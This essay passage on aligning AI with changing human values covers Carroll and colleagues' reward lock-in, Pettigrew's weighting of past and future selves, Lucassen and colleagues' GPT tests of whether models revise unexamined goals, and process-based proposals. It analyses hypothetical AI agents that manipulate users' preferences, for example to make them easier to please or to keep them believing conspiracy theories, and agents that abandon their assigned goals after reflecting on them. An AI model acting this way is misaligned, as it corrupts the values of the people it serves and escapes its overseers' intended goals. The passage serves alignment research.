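An AI that serves Bob's initial preferences protects him if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories, but if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, it will keep him one and convert him back if he recovers. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They warn that periodically re-measuring his preferences may not help, because he may say each time that he wants to stay as he is.

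Serving a person's initial preferences can also change them for the worse. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An AI that serves this ambition will push him to write poetry and will keep encouraging him after he comes to hate it.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules and find that each one either allows harmful influence or is too cautious. Applied to Nora's agent, the rules and their main weaknesses are:

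| Rule | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Please Nora as she is at each moment | The agent gains by making her easier to please |
| Please Nora as she is at the end | The agent may change her in any way that she ends up approving |
| Please Nora as she was at the start | Her first values get locked in, or she gets a life she comes to hate |
| Use the values she would have developed without the agent | The agent can't help her improve on those values, and may still influence her |
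| Please her at each moment, but leave the development of her values unchanged | The agent may be able to do almost nothing |
| Look only one step ahead | Quick tricks such as clickbait still work |
| Serve one privileged set of values, such as those CEV would produce | Somebody has to choose the set, and serving it can still change her |
| Act only in ways that every Nora she could become likes at least as much as inaction | Often no action qualifies |

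A purely mathematical rule may be unable to do better. Carroll and colleagues describe an AI personal trainer that nudges a tired person to exercise until they become energetic and welcome the nudging. This example has the same mathematical structure as Bob's, yet many people would approve of the nudging. So the ratings alone can't show whether a change is growth or corruption, and Armstrong had found that a person's satisfaction afterward can't show it either.

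Carroll and colleagues suggest that letting people rate changes in themselves may help, although their model can't directly represent such ratings. Armstrong's scheme already has meta-preferences for this purpose. Bob can say in advance that he never wants to become a conspiracy theorist, and the tired person can ask the trainer to push them. This is a good argument for consulting present preferences about change, but people can give instructions only about changes they can foresee.

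### Giving weight to past and future selves

In Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), Pettigrew explains that he wrote his book after a long struggle over whether to adopt a child, knowing that becoming a parent might change what he valued. He proposes treating a person as a group of selves with different values and deciding by a weighted average of what those selves want. In his view, future selves deserve some weight because they have to live with the decision, and past selves deserve some if they made sacrifices that put the present self where it is. The present self may count for a little more than the others. Pettigrew admits that these principles leave "a lot of wiggle room" about the exact weights.

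Suppose the agent gives Nora's first-year self a weight of *w* and her second-year self a weight of 1 − *w*. Sending the stories and serving chicken then scores 2*w* + 10(1 − *w*), while leaving her alone scores 7, so the agent will send the stories if *w* is below 0.375. If she becomes untroubled without help, it will switch to chicken if *w* is below 0.5. An agent with a weight between 0.375 and 0.5 will therefore respect a change that she makes herself but have no reason to cause one.

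This is the behavior most people would want, but the right range depends on the ratings. If the stories led Nora to rate chicken 15, the range would run from about 0.62 to 0.67, and an agent with a weight of 0.45 would send her the stories. For any weight below 1, an agent will change her if doing so would make her happy enough with chicken.

The method also requires ratings that mean the same thing to different selves. Carroll and colleagues imagine the original Bob lowering his rating of conspiracy theories enough to keep the AI from converting him. The converted Bob could respond by raising his own rating, and neither would have a reason to stop adjusting.

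One of Pettigrew's cases suggests that a later self's approval should sometimes count for very little. Deborah wants a baby but has a virus, and a child she conceives now will have an extremely high chance of developing an aggressive cancer at around forty. A child she conceives after waiting three months would not have this risk. But if she conceives now, she will probably love that child too much to swap them for the healthy child she could have had. Her later gratitude for this child is a poor reason not to wait. Similarly, an agent shouldn't treat Nora's future enjoyment of chicken as a reason to make her indifferent to hens.

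### Whether an AI would keep unreflective goals

Lock-in is a worry only if an AI keeps the goals people give it, and an AI with goals based on people's unexamined preferences might revise those goals after thinking them through. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (Lucassen, Henry and colleagues, 2024) describes how this could happen as AI gets better at long tasks. A good problem solver steps back from its current approach when reconsidering part of its plan would change what it does next. An AI that did this perfectly would also reconsider its highest goals whenever doing so would change its actions. If it had kept those goals only because it had never examined them, it would then drop them.

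Lucassen and colleagues ran two of their three tests on the OpenAI models GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. In the first, they told the models to solve quadratic equations by factoring and to switch to the quadratic formula only if necessary, and interrupted them at intervals to ask whether to change approach. GPT-4 became noticeably more likely to recommend a change just before it switched, as a model that steps back well should, and GPT-3.5-turbo did not. The second test asked the models which of two cards they would rather have in the game Dominion. GPT-4's preferences contained far fewer cycles than GPT-3.5-turbo's, and it always chose to remove a cycle when the researchers pointed one out. GPT-3.5-turbo did so less consistently. The third test, which also included GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o, involved learning which of three options gave the highest reward, and showed no obvious trend.

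Lucassen and colleagues take this as a preliminary sign that both risks grow with capability. It is weak evidence about moral goals, and all of these models are now far behind the best. Different ways of asking whether to change approach produced conflicting answers, and the researchers had to pick one arbitrarily. They meant to use only equations that don't factor, but both examples they print of the models' work can be solved by factoring. A cycle is also clearly a mistake in a game with a fixed objective, so an AI that removes one there might still accept that Nora both enjoys meat and cares what happens to animals.

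Armstrong's proposal avoids part of this problem because the synthesis resolves Nora's contradictions before the AI receives its utility function. The AI then has no preference cycles to remove and little reason to change its goal. But this stability also makes lock-in more likely, and the AI might preserve Nora's mistakes permanently. If the AI instead revised her values on reflection, it might lose what she cares about.

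### Aiming at a good process

Other proposals would have AI support a process that lets people keep revising their values. Laukkonen and colleagues would let users choose how much guidance they receive. They also want AI systems to keep adapting, with many legitimate centers of oversight instead of one. Their proposal answers Fernando's complaint well, because his older self could choose a different kind of help. It also partly addresses cruelty, because it requires AI to remain safe and cooperative whatever the user wants.

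They don't think AI should satisfy every preference, however inappropriate, but they leave the choice of goals to individuals and communities. A moral error that a whole community shares could therefore last as long as the community keeps choosing it. Consent also does little to protect people whom an AI has already changed. Bob the conspiracy theorist would readily authorize an AI to show him more conspiracy theories.

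William MacAskill proposes a process for society as a whole in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026). Viatopia is his name for a state of society that is on course for a nearly ideal future, even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like. He compares such a society to a teenager who doesn't know what career to choose but knows that a good education will keep options open. He rejects designing a utopia, because past utopias look terrible to later generations. He also thinks solving urgent problems one at a time is not enough, because superintelligent AI will raise many huge problems at once and people will need a way to prioritize.

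His provisional list of conditions includes material abundance, very low risk of catastrophe, a wide range of futures that remain possible, and debates in which better arguments win over time. One version of viatopia is the "long reflection", a safe and stable period in which people work out what the most flourishing society would be.

Viatopia is the most direct answer to Dai, since people could pursue it before they had settled how to do philosophy or whether there is a moral truth. It also leaves room for moral growth. But somebody must decide which arguments are better, and Leibo and colleagues observe that communities disagree about what a good argument is. MacAskill also wants these arrangements to be hard to overturn. That would lock in the rules for changing values, so a bad rule could last as long as a bad value.

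People in a comfortable society might also not want to question their values. MacAskill would encourage people to want to reflect, which goes beyond serving their present preferences if they are content with their values.

Specifying a process also leaves open what Nora's agent should do in the meantime. It could serve her present preferences in decisions that she can reverse, and follow a separate rule against closing off her future choices. It would buy this week's groceries according to her present values, but it wouldn't sign a fifty-year contract with a chicken farm, even if she asked it to.
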